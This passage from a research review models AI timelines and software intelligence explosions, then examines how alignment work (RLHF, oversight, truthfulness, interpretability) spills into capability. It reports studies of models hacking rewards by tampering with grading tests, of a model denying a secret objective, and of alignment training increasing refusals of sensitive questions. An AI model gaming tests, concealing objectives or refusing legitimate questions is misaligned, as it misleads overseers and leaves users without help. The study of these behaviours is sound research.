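where $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. Time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates between 2019 and 2025. For that to happen in this model, $\gamma$ must have been constant, which makes growth in time horizon proportional to growth in compute.

The paper's appendix uses 0.454 for $\gamma$ and 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$. With these values, ten times the compute for both training and experiments lengthens the time horizon 7.7-fold, compared with 2.8-fold for ten times the training compute and no change in software.

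To test whether $\gamma$ is constant, the researchers compared different sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models used nearly the same algorithms and data methods but different amounts of compute. If the theory is right, the logarithm of time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families. Across 30 data points, a single slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. The share rose to 94.9% when they replaced each model's actual compute with the compute an efficiently planned run would have needed to reach the same loss.

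The fit is good, though there were only two families and the line flattened somewhat at the top. It supports only the part of the theory that concerns $\gamma$. Software was the same within each family by design, so the comparison can't show whether growth in experiment compute causes software progress. The theory assumes that it does, and about half of the projected effect of compute depends on that assumption.

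For their forecast, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that can complete one-month tasks half the time then arrives in 2033, rather than in 2029 as it would have if the past trend had continued. AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than on the trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. The delays also grow if $\gamma$ declines as compute rises, and the flattening is weak evidence that it does. AI that can complete one-week tasks half the time would then arrive seven years later than on the trend, instead of two.

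Adding staff to the model changes little. In the paper's rough calculation, halving compute growth slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% with staff included, instead of 50%. The calculation uses 0.67 as the weight of labour, but Ho and Whitfill's estimate has 0.67 as the weight of compute. Swapping the weights would bring the figure closer to 50%.

A more serious problem for policy is the assumption that the rate of software progress adjusts immediately when compute growth slows. In the research equation, the gap between the current rate and the new steady rate halves in roughly $\ln 2/(\lambda g_R)$ years. With $\lambda = 0.6$, halving the gap takes nine months if compute grows 4.5-fold a year, but almost three years if growth falls to 1.5-fold. After a sharp slowdown, software would therefore keep improving faster than the forecast for some time.

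### AI researchers on fixed hardware

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* starts at the point where AI can do all the research at an AI company. Its model keeps compute constant from then on. Research input combines cognitive labour $L$ and experiment compute $C$:

$$R = L^{\alpha} C^{1-\alpha}$$

Labour grows in proportion to software efficiency while $C$ stays fixed, so returns are only $\alpha$ times their usual size. Forethought's $r$ is therefore $\alpha\lambda/\beta$. Its median of 1.2 corresponds to $\alpha = 0.5$, $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.25$. At these values, each doubling of software efficiency initially takes about 97% as long as the previous one.

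This makes published values of $r$ easy to misread. Without the factor $\alpha$, Forethought's median would be 2.4, two and a half times Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI. Forethought also defines software progress more broadly, including the benefit of making AI researchers smarter as well as more numerous.

The median comes from a historical estimate for image recognition, which Forethought adjusted in several steps:

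| Step | Value of $r$ afterwards |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training also produces more capable researchers | 2.8 |
| Add fine-tuning, scaffolding and similar improvements | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer look for methods at new hardware scales | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

The upward adjustments multiply the original figure by almost three, and the downward ones then divide the result by more than three. All of them involve a lot of judgement, and a modest change to any one could push the median below 1. Forethought's range of 0.4 to 3.6 reflects this uncertainty and includes both rapid acceleration and progress that quickly fades.

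The model also caps software efficiency, which Forethought guesses could rise another 6 to 16 OOMs before reaching its limit. The estimate starts from AI that took $10^{28}$ FLOP to train, whereas a human brain uses about $10^{24}$ FLOP over a lifetime of learning. Allowing for uncertainty, this gap suggests that AI could improve by 2 to 6 OOMs before it learns as efficiently as people do. The other 4 to 10 would come from learning better than people, for instance with more data and better teaching material. The upper end is very speculative.

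As software approaches the ceiling, $r$ falls steadily towards zero. If it starts at 1.2 with 11 OOMs to go, it drops below 1 after about 1.8 OOMs, and progress then begins to slow. Progress also jumps in speed at the start, when AI takes over the research, by a median factor of eight. From these assumptions, Forethought estimates a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen within a year, and a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Three years of progress means a thousandfold increase in effective compute, which here comes entirely from software.

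In this model, compute only slows software progress. The median of 1.2 already includes deductions for hardware that has stopped growing, so it is the wrong software ratio for a world in which training runs keep getting larger.

### A model with growing compute and automated research

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the AI Futures Project's model, which allows for both growing compute and automated research. Better AI speeds up coding, so a company can run experiments faster. It also improves *research taste*, the ability to choose promising directions and experiments and to learn from the results. Experiment compute limits how many experiments the company can run, and taste determines how much it gains from each one.

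A tenfold increase in compute can improve software in two ways. The company can run more experiments straight away, and it can train a better model that will later choose and run experiments more skilfully. The simulation produces the software ratio, which changes as the simulation proceeds.

Once AI has automated coding, faster coding helps less and less because experiment compute runs short. The model's fastest scenarios depend on research taste. With the parameters that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project chose, improvements in taste alone would make progress accelerate in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the previous one. An earlier model from the same group left out experiment compute, and including it delayed the median date at which AI matches the best human coders by about a year.

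The drawback of the added detail is that it requires more parameters, and the forecast can depend heavily on one of them. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. It points out that a single one of the 33, which controls whether growth in time horizons speeds up, could move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) has since added two other ways to estimate that date, from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up their engineers.

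The same update added the time a company needs to retrain its AI with new algorithms, which the model had previously left out. The model now simulates the leading AI model's training run, which makes progress after full automation somewhat slower. The simulation also lets the AI Futures Project estimate the effects of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development.

### Can labour replace compute?

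The models' predictions differ most when a company has plenty of AI researchers but little compute for experiments. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* sets it to 1, so extra labour always helps, though less and less. Even then, if compute has two thirds of the weight in research, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, holding compute fixed leaves only a third of the returns, and all their central estimates of $r$ fall below 1.

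With an elasticity below 1, progress also has a maximum speed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains this with a standard formula, in which $K$ is compute, $L$ is cognitive labour and $Y$ is the speed of software progress:

$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

The elasticity is $1/(1-\rho)$. $Y$, $L$ and $K$ all equal 1 today. If $\rho$ is negative and $K$ stays at 1, the term $L^{\rho}$ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and $Y$ approaches $2^{-1/\rho}$. Epoch AI had suggested $\rho = -0.4$, based on a study of US manufacturing. This gives a maximum of $2^{2.5}$, or about six times today's speed, no matter how many AI researchers there are or how clever they become.

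| $\rho$ | Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2× | 2× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9× | 5.7× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18× | 1,024× |
| 0 | 1 | 32× | No maximum |

Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, doubts that studies of manufacturing are a good guide to AI research. They cover perhaps twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer. Over longer periods, firms reorganise to make better use of whichever input is plentiful, and very fast AI researchers might do so within weeks, for example by running smaller experiments, designing them better, stopping unpromising ones early or switching to research that needs little compute.

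Davidson thinks that $\rho$ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, mainly because he finds a maximum speed below 10 implausible, and one below 30 rather implausible. He bases this on intuition informed by conversations with AI researchers. He also argues that the exact value within this range matters little early on, while labour grows by one to three OOMs. The formula only partly supports this, because at a thousand times the labour, progress is already three times as fast with $\rho = 0$ as with $\rho = -0.2$.

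Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024, so if the two were good substitutes, companies should have shifted strongly towards compute. The estimate was 2.58, which would mean labour can easily replace compute.

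They then repeated the analysis assuming that research needs experiments close in size to the largest training runs. The relevant input is then research compute divided by training compute, which is roughly the number of such experiments a company can run. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

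The data are too limited to show which version is right. There were only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and the researchers had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, which made the number of large experiments constant. They acknowledge that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

The difference between the two versions matters even more for a policy that allows larger training runs. If research depends on the raw amount of experiment compute, increasing both kinds of compute tenfold produces the software ratio of $\lambda/\beta$ derived above. But if it depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, the same increase adds nothing, because each experiment also uses ten times as much compute. Enlarging training runs tenfold with fixed experiment compute would then cut the number of experiments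 by 90% and slow software progress.

Davidson has a good argument against this extreme version. Training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips over the past decade, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet software progress didn't slow. But larger research teams may have made up for some of the loss. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, but they consider the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed.

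Researchers also disagree about how better software affects experiments. Davidson argues that algorithms that are twice as efficient let a company run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so neither input is really fixed. Whitfill and Wu point out that the same algorithms also raise the capability of the largest training run, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. The main open question is whether AI researchers could keep learning from experiments that fall further behind the frontier. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much progress they make.

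Human labour could also be a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another, some of which only humans can do. More efficient software adds AI labour to tasks AI can already do, while more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. A simulation that represents both improvements as extra copies of the same AI researcher can't distinguish these effects.

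### Gains from the training run itself

In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho objects that simulations of a software intelligence explosion attribute all software progress to research effort, or to research effort and experiment compute. Some known methods save more compute as training runs grow, so part of the measured progress came from larger training runs and needed no new research. Fitting the research equation to all the measured progress therefore makes research look more productive than it is.

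Adding a term for these gains shows how much they could matter:

$$g_S = r\,g_R + \theta\,g_C$$

Here $g_C$ is the growth rate of training compute, and $\theta$ is the number of OOMs of software efficiency that known methods gain from each OOM of training compute. The estimates below use Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for OpenAI and assume that the company's training compute grew as fast as its total compute. With $\theta = 0.1$, about the slope that Ant Group's experiments imply for mixture-of-experts models, $r$ falls from 0.95 to 0.84. With $\theta = 0.39$, the slope for Transformers over LSTMs, $r$ falls to 0.51, though the leading companies had already switched to Transformers by then.

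The omission causes opposite errors in different scenarios. If hardware is fixed, the gains from larger runs disappear, so a simulation that counts them as gains from research will predict too much progress. If training runs keep growing while a policy restrains research, those gains continue, and the same simulation may predict too little.

Forethought's 2025 model partly accounts for this. It lowers $r$ from 3 to 1.7 on the assumption that researchers had been finding easy improvements at each new scale of hardware. Forethought based the size of this reduction on two estimates for image recognition. OpenAI found that efficiency doubled every 16 months at a fixed level of performance, while Epoch AI's broader estimate was every 9 months. Applying that ratio to language models is a guess, but the adjustment is large.

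Ho sees ways around the problem. AI researchers might find many improvements that work equally well at any scale, or a few that work exceptionally well in large runs. They might also improve data and reinforcement-learning environments, which may depend less on scale. He suspects this would be hard, because otherwise human researchers would have done more of it already.

He also thinks that earlier studies underestimated how fast software improves. Using his best guess of tenfold progress a year instead of threefold would roughly double $r$ in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, from 0.95 to 2.0. Subtracting the larger of the two scale effects would still leave $r$ at about 1.6. But if compute were fixed and carried two thirds of the weight, $r$ would fall to about 0.5, which is too low for progress to accelerate.

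Ho thinks the missing gains and other compute bottlenecks make an explosion less likely but don't rule it out. He gives about a 15% chance to five OOMs of software progress in a single year. Davidson, allowing for compute bottlenecks, gives a 10 to 40% chance to nearly the same outcome.

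## How alignment research makes models more capable

The simulations above treat software progress as the result of people and AI systems trying to make AI better. Alignment research has a different aim, but some of it raises capability as well. The most direct check is to test a model before and after safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses such a comparison to define the *alignment tax*:

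**alignment tax = benchmark score before safety training − benchmark score after it**

A positive tax means that the model got worse at the test. A negative tax is a capability spillover.

Benchmarks measure only how safety work affects the model itself. Such work can also speed up AI progress by making a model easier to use or a product easier to sell.

| What the safety work does | How it speeds up AI progress | Does it raise effective compute? |
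|---|---|---|
| Makes existing ability usable | Users get good answers without elaborate prompts | Only on tests where the model had the ability but didn't show it |
| Supplies a better training signal | The model learns more from the same training run | Yes |
| Reveals faults that developers then fix | Training stops rewarding the wrong behaviour | Yes, if the fix improves general performance |
| Makes a product safe enough to sell | Revenue and investment pay for more chips | Only by adding physical compute |

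Extra chips bought with the revenue from a safer product count as physical compute, so they lower the measured software ratio even though software research produced that revenue. Ease of use also has an indirect effect, because AI companies' own engineers use the models, and a more helpful coding assistant adds to the research input in the simulations.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

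Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known safety technique to end up in commercial products. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train AI systems on goals that are hard to write down as a formula. Part of their motivation was the worry that a system's objectives might not match people's values. They showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of an AI agent playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. A second network, the *reward model*, learned to predict the answers using

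$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the total rewards it assigns to the two clips. The agent then trained to maximise the predicted reward.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) provided a better training signal from the start. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. On some tasks, agents trained on human feedback did better than agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the human comparisons gave more useful guidance at intermediate steps.

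In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to GPT-3. Contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's outputs. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on the examples, trained a reward model to predict the rankings, and then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to give answers that the reward model scored highly. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT took about $5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, less than 2% of the $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP used to pretrain GPT-3.

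This result does not imply a hundredfold gain in effective compute. The prompts came mostly from people using OpenAI's models through its API. Nearly half asked for a piece of writing, and only about 18% involved classification or answering questions. The result also depended heavily on whether the output was an answer at all. When asked for a story in French about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 produced more story requests. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it produced multiple-choice options, though it answered that question properly about half of the time.

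A better prompt closes part of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes InstructGPT's training as a process that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

RLHF at first made the model worse on academic tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement-learning stage removed most but not all of this loss. The 1.3-billion-parameter model from the well-known comparison also scored slightly lower on a truthfulness test than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

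Results for GPT-4 were similar. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the model averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions before RLHF and 74.0% after it. Scores on individual exams changed more, rising 10 points on the quantitative part of the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and falling almost 7 on the writing part of the SAT. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that the base model scored 3 to 5% better than the released model on medical questions. Multiple-choice tests probably understate the benefit of following instructions, but OpenAI found it hard to compare the two models fairly on anything else.

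RLHF probably increased investment in AI more than it increased effective compute. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model for its customers, the first time it had used its alignment research in a product. In late 2022 it released ChatGPT, which was also trained with RLHF. In the comments on Paul Christiano's essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one reader argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano disagreed. He said supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and estimated that ChatGPT's release brought powerful AI forward by a few weeks at most. The reader's best counterexample was Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which behaved too badly to be a viable product and seemed to lack RLHF, though this account of its training was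 a guess.

RLHF also helped make reinforcement learning a standard stage of language-model training. Developers later used that stage to teach models mathematics and coding, with programs checking the answers. Alignment research deserves only part of the credit for this, since reinforcement learning is much older than RLHF and checking answers with programs doesn't require human preferences.

### Oversight of hard tasks and AI feedback

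RLHF works only if people can tell which answer is better. *Scalable oversight* is research on ways to judge work that people can't easily check, such as a long proof or a large program. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, an overview of work that serves both aims, lists AI critics that help human raters, debates between models, and feedback on each step of the reasoning instead of only on the final answer. It also lists Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers and AI feedback replaces some of the human feedback.

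A method that helps people supervise very capable AI would also help them build it, and the potential spillover is larger than for RLHF. If developers could score scientific arguments or business plans as reliably as programs score mathematics and code, they could use reinforcement learning to train models to produce those too.

One of the clearest measurements so far shows no such gain. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used AI feedback to reduce *hallucinations*, false statements that a model presents as facts, in Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. A stronger model with web search labelled Gemma's claims and its attempts to correct them. The researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that read Gemma's internal activity, to reproduce those labels. Gemma then learned to retract or correct doubtful claims, with the probes supplying part of the reward. Computing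 the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 if the stronger model had been the judge.

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations, but only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from Gemma making fewer false claims in the first place. The rest came from corrections the system made while running, for which it chose the best of 32 attempts.

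Gemma's general ability hardly changed. Its score rose from 26.3% to 27.3% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and fell from 69.2% to 67.2% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Prasad and colleagues consider the two models similar. But the two-point drop on MMLU is unlikely to be chance, because the test has about 14,000 questions. The one-point rise on GPQA could easily be chance, because that test has only a few hundred. Their results on a mathematics benchmark aren't very informative, because the original model scored 23.3% in their setup, compared with a published 83.8%.

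This feedback targeted a single behaviour, and the same technique might improve general ability more if developers used it to teach a broader skill. When the researchers chose the best of 256 corrections, the probes did nearly 15 percentage points better than Gemma's own written ratings. Gemma's internal activity contained information about which corrections were good that its ratings didn't reflect, which suggests the model has unused ability that developers could put to use.

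### Reward hacking

A model *hacks* its reward when it gets a high score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests that grade its code. This worries alignment researchers because a more capable model might cheat in ways that people don't notice, and it bothers developers because they want code that works. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) calls reward hacking a key bottleneck for improving capability. In its experiments, DeepSeek-R1-Zero hacked far more often on identical tasks than DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same reinforcement learning.

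*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) measured how much capability models can lose when they learn to cheat in training. The researchers trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on coding problems in an environment where write access let them cheat. The models ended up cheating 99.9% and 78.9% of the time, and their first attempts solved only 1.2% and 1.9% of the test problems. In further experiments with two Qwen models, giving suspicious attempts less influence on training reduced cheating and restored coding performance. In an environment without the loophole, none of the countermeasures measurably changed coding ability.

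The size of the spillover therefore depends on the baseline, as required software does. A countermeasure greatly helps a developer whose training run would otherwise collapse into cheating, but adds little for one who can close the loophole by removing write access. Alignment research should help most on open-ended tasks, where nobody can list all the loopholes in advance.

Some countermeasures also reduce performance. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for studying how hacking emerges, compared several on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and all of them brought hacking below 20%. Inoculation prompting, a popular technique that changes the prompts used in training, held back the model's real performance early on, and that performance only partly recovered. Penalizing detected hacks let real performance keep improving, as did removing examples of cheating from the data used before reinforcement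 learning.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tested a method for reducing cheating that doesn't require developers to detect it or redesign the reward. Without the method, reinforcement learning on coding tasks produced a model that cheated in about half of its responses under one of the prompts tested. The method made the model cheat much less under every prompt while keeping the accuracy it had gained from reinforcement learning. That makes the method attractive to developers, but it doesn't make the model more capable than reinforcement learning alone does.

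### Truthfulness

Truthfulness combines three properties. A model is accurate if its beliefs are correct, calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, and honest if it reports what it believes. Work on accuracy is capability research, but work on calibration and honesty need not be.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy by comparing a model's beliefs with its statements under pressure. Across 27 models, the rank correlation with training compute was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty. This shows that honesty doesn't automatically improve with capability. It doesn't prove that compute makes models dishonest, since larger models also differ from smaller ones in other ways.

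Calibration is closer to capability. In ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence $q$ with each answer and changed the reward to

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is highest when the model states $q = p$, and it then equals $p^2$. The model gets the most reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true confidence, so in theory better calibration costs no accuracy.

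The researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on questions that require combining several facts, and also tested it on six other datasets. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
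| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward lowered accuracy by about one point on the trained task and raised it by about two points on other tasks, which would be a small spillover if it also appeared in other models. But when the researchers used a version of the method that trained on mathematics and added a warm-up stage with written examples of reasoning about uncertainty, accuracy on unrelated tasks fell significantly.

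Good confidence estimates can also make a model's existing knowledge more useful. Damani and colleagues had a model answer the same question several times and gave more weight to answers with higher confidence estimates, which improved accuracy without further training.

Training can make a model more honest without making it more capable. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short dialogues in which the model answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully stated whether its answer had been correct. They then gave the original and fine-tuned models longer tasks with an objective to keep secret, and questioned them afterwards. The original model always denied having a secret objective. The fine-tuned model almost always admitted it, and almost never confessed to one it didn't have. It was no better or worse at achieving the secret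 objectives or avoiding detection, and its general capabilities didn't change significantly.

Honesty training may still help developers build the next model. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. OpenAI expects these reports to help it monitor models and "improve training". If the reports help developers find a faulty reward, the benefit will appear in a later model's scores, not in a comparison of the honest model before and after honesty training.

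### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a model. Developers who understand a model better may be able to improve it faster, and *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes one way to do so. Suppose that the ratings used to train a model reward flattery as well as good answers. The researchers' method artificially strengthens the model's internal representation of flattery and measures how much more likely each response becomes. With $A$ as the change in the logarithm of that likelihood, the method assumes that

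$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{target}} + \lambda A$$

and removes the part of the reward that flattery explains, $\lambda A$. If flattery had been drowning out useful feedback, the corrected reward could also teach the model more from the same data.

Interpretability tools can also make a model much less accurate when people use them to control it directly. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer, a tool that turns a request such as "be empathetic" into changes to a model's internal activity. On 171 questions from MMLU, it reduced accuracy from 64% to 46% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and from 86% to 73% for one with 70 billion. Asking for the same behaviour in the prompt did not reduce accuracy. Most of the 14 behaviours tested were matters of style, such as humour, so the experiment is better evidence about this tool than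 about safety methods in general.

### Is spillover inevitable?

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that advances in alignment almost always speed up AI progress. Aligning a model means, at least in part, getting it to do what its developers and users want, which is also much of what makes a model useful. Companies will therefore quickly use such advances in their products, which bring in money, and in their engineers' tools, which speed up research. Critch extends the argument to interpretability, which helps developers understand what they are building, and to truthfulness, since people can ask a truthful model to help build a dangerous one.

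This argument doesn't depend on benchmark scores, so an unchanged score doesn't refute it. Li and colleagues' honesty training didn't change general ability, but a company might give longer and riskier tasks to a model that honestly reports what it has done. An exception would be a safety method that makes a model no more useful to anyone building or buying AI.

Refusal training comes close to being an exception. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested 26 models on cultural knowledge and found that alignment training made them refuse sensitive questions more often. Their accuracy on the sensitive questions they did answer was no lower than before training, and on average it was higher, though this may partly be because they refused questions they would have got wrong. These refusals make a model less useful to people with legitimate questions. But they can also make a product acceptable to regulators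 and cautious customers, so even this work may attract investment.

Other safety training lowers general ability. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that most of the methods it compared made models significantly worse at mathematics and coding. The method it proposes mostly kept the drop within 1%, and the largest drop was 2.67%. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding synthetic data to pretraining to improve alignment had only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

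*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the "safety tax" as an inevitable loss of general ability when models are made safer, and cites a study in which safer models lost more of it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. Measuring both is also better than assuming a gain.

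Critch's argument is also weaker for some of the properties that matter most to alignment researchers. A model could be very profitable while having no concern for people, as long as it had no opportunity to act on aims of its own. Changing what it would do with such an opportunity wouldn't make it write better code. The change might make developers more willing to deploy the model, but only if they had been worried about its aims and could check the improvement.

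If "capability" means anything that makes AI more useful, then much alignment research is capability research by definition, and calling spillover inevitable tells us little more. If "capability" means effective compute, a single project can avoid spillover, since several of the methods above changed a safety property and left general ability the same or slightly worse.

Alignment research as a whole is almost certain to produce some gain in effective compute as long as companies are free to use the results. If each of 50 independent alignment projects had a 5% chance of producing a generally useful training method, the chance of at least one such method would be 92%. Companies would adopt that method and could ignore the ones that made their models worse, so the field could speed up AI progress even if the average safety method lowered test scores.

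## How large the capability spillover is and whether to avoid it

If safety research as a field almost inevitably raises capability somewhat, the important question is how large that gain is relative to the gain in safety. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) warned that naive attempts to make AI safer can backfire, and proposed judging research by whether it improves the balance between safety and general capabilities. They call capability spillover a *capabilities externality*.

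General capabilities here are abilities that help with almost any task, such as prediction, reasoning, planning, efficiency and following clear instructions. Commercial value alone doesn't count, so much of what worries Critch falls outside the definition. Work that makes customers trust an assistant more, but doesn't improve its reasoning, has no capabilities externality. Defenders of this narrow definition accept that safer products attract investment, but think the effect is very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. They add that the same objection would apply to any public discussion of AI risk, which also draws attention to AI.

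To judge whether a method improves the balance between safety and capability, we have to compare it with what would have happened anyway. Suppose that, across ordinary models, every 10 points of general capability come with 4 points on some safety test. A method that adds 10 points of capability and 4 of safety only follows this trend, as training a larger model would. But a method that adds 4 points of safety with only 2 of capability improves the balance, because that much capability would normally come with only 0.8 points of safety.

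On this view, the list of worthwhile safety topics can change. Training image classifiers to withstand deliberately misleading inputs has made them more robust but less accurate on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. If such training became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, companies would adopt it for that reason, and safety researchers could work on something else.

### Testing the safety benchmarks

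Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether common safety benchmarks measure anything that general capability doesn't already explain. Their title, *Safetywashing*, is their word for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

They collected the scores of 27 base models and 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have the same mean and variance, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. The capability score of model $i$ is then

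$$\text{capability score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

where $B$ is the table of rescaled results, with a row for each model, and $PC_1$ is the list of weights. This single score captured 71% of the variation among chat models and 78% among base models. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.6 and Mixtral 8x22B, a large open-weight model of the time, scored 4.9.

Ren and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, and did the same with training compute where they could estimate it. They called a correlation below 40% low. Many safety benchmarks came out far above that, including two that developers used to measure alignment with human preferences:

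| Alignment benchmark | Correlation with capability score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (AI judges rate answers to 80 conversations) | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena (users vote between two anonymous models) | 62.1% | 61.5% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. MT-Bench's correlation with the combined capability score is higher, but the two figures aren't quite comparable because a combined score is less noisy than a single benchmark. If one component explains 71% of the variation, a typical capability benchmark must have a correlation of about 84% with that component. MT-Bench is close to that, and Chatbot Arena is clearly below it.

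The sample was also small. Even if all 26 chat models had Chatbot Arena scores and counted as independent, the 95% interval for that correlation would run from about 30% to 80%, which includes values that count as low by the study's own standard. The models ranged from tiny to large, so differences in size could easily outweigh all their other differences. A comparison of today's leading models, which differ much less, might give a different result.

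Not every safety benchmark tracked capability, and Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which ones would. They found the usual verbal arguments for and against treating alignment as separate from capability unreliable, and recommended routinely reporting how new safety benchmarks correlate with capability. The MASK benchmark, described in the previous section, is a later test of this kind. It found a decline in honesty that a truthfulness test mixing accuracy with honesty would have hidden.

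### What the correlations don't measure

None of these correlations shows that safety research makes models more capable. Training compute raises scores on both mathematics and MT-Bench, because raters like correct answers, so the two scores would be correlated even if nobody had ever done any safety research.

A low correlation doesn't show that spillover is absent either. Suppose honesty is unrelated to capability across today's models, and someone invents a way to train honesty that also improves reasoning. The honesty benchmark would have looked safe to work on beforehand. Rank correlations also ignore the size of effects, so a benchmark could have a correlation of 90% with capability even if its scores barely change as capability rises.

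Estimating spillover requires before-and-after comparisons like those in the previous section, which mostly found small changes in either direction. But these comparisons can't detect the rarer case in which other researchers use an idea from safety research to build something much better. The available estimates of that effect are rough calculations about the whole field.

### Estimates from the size of the field

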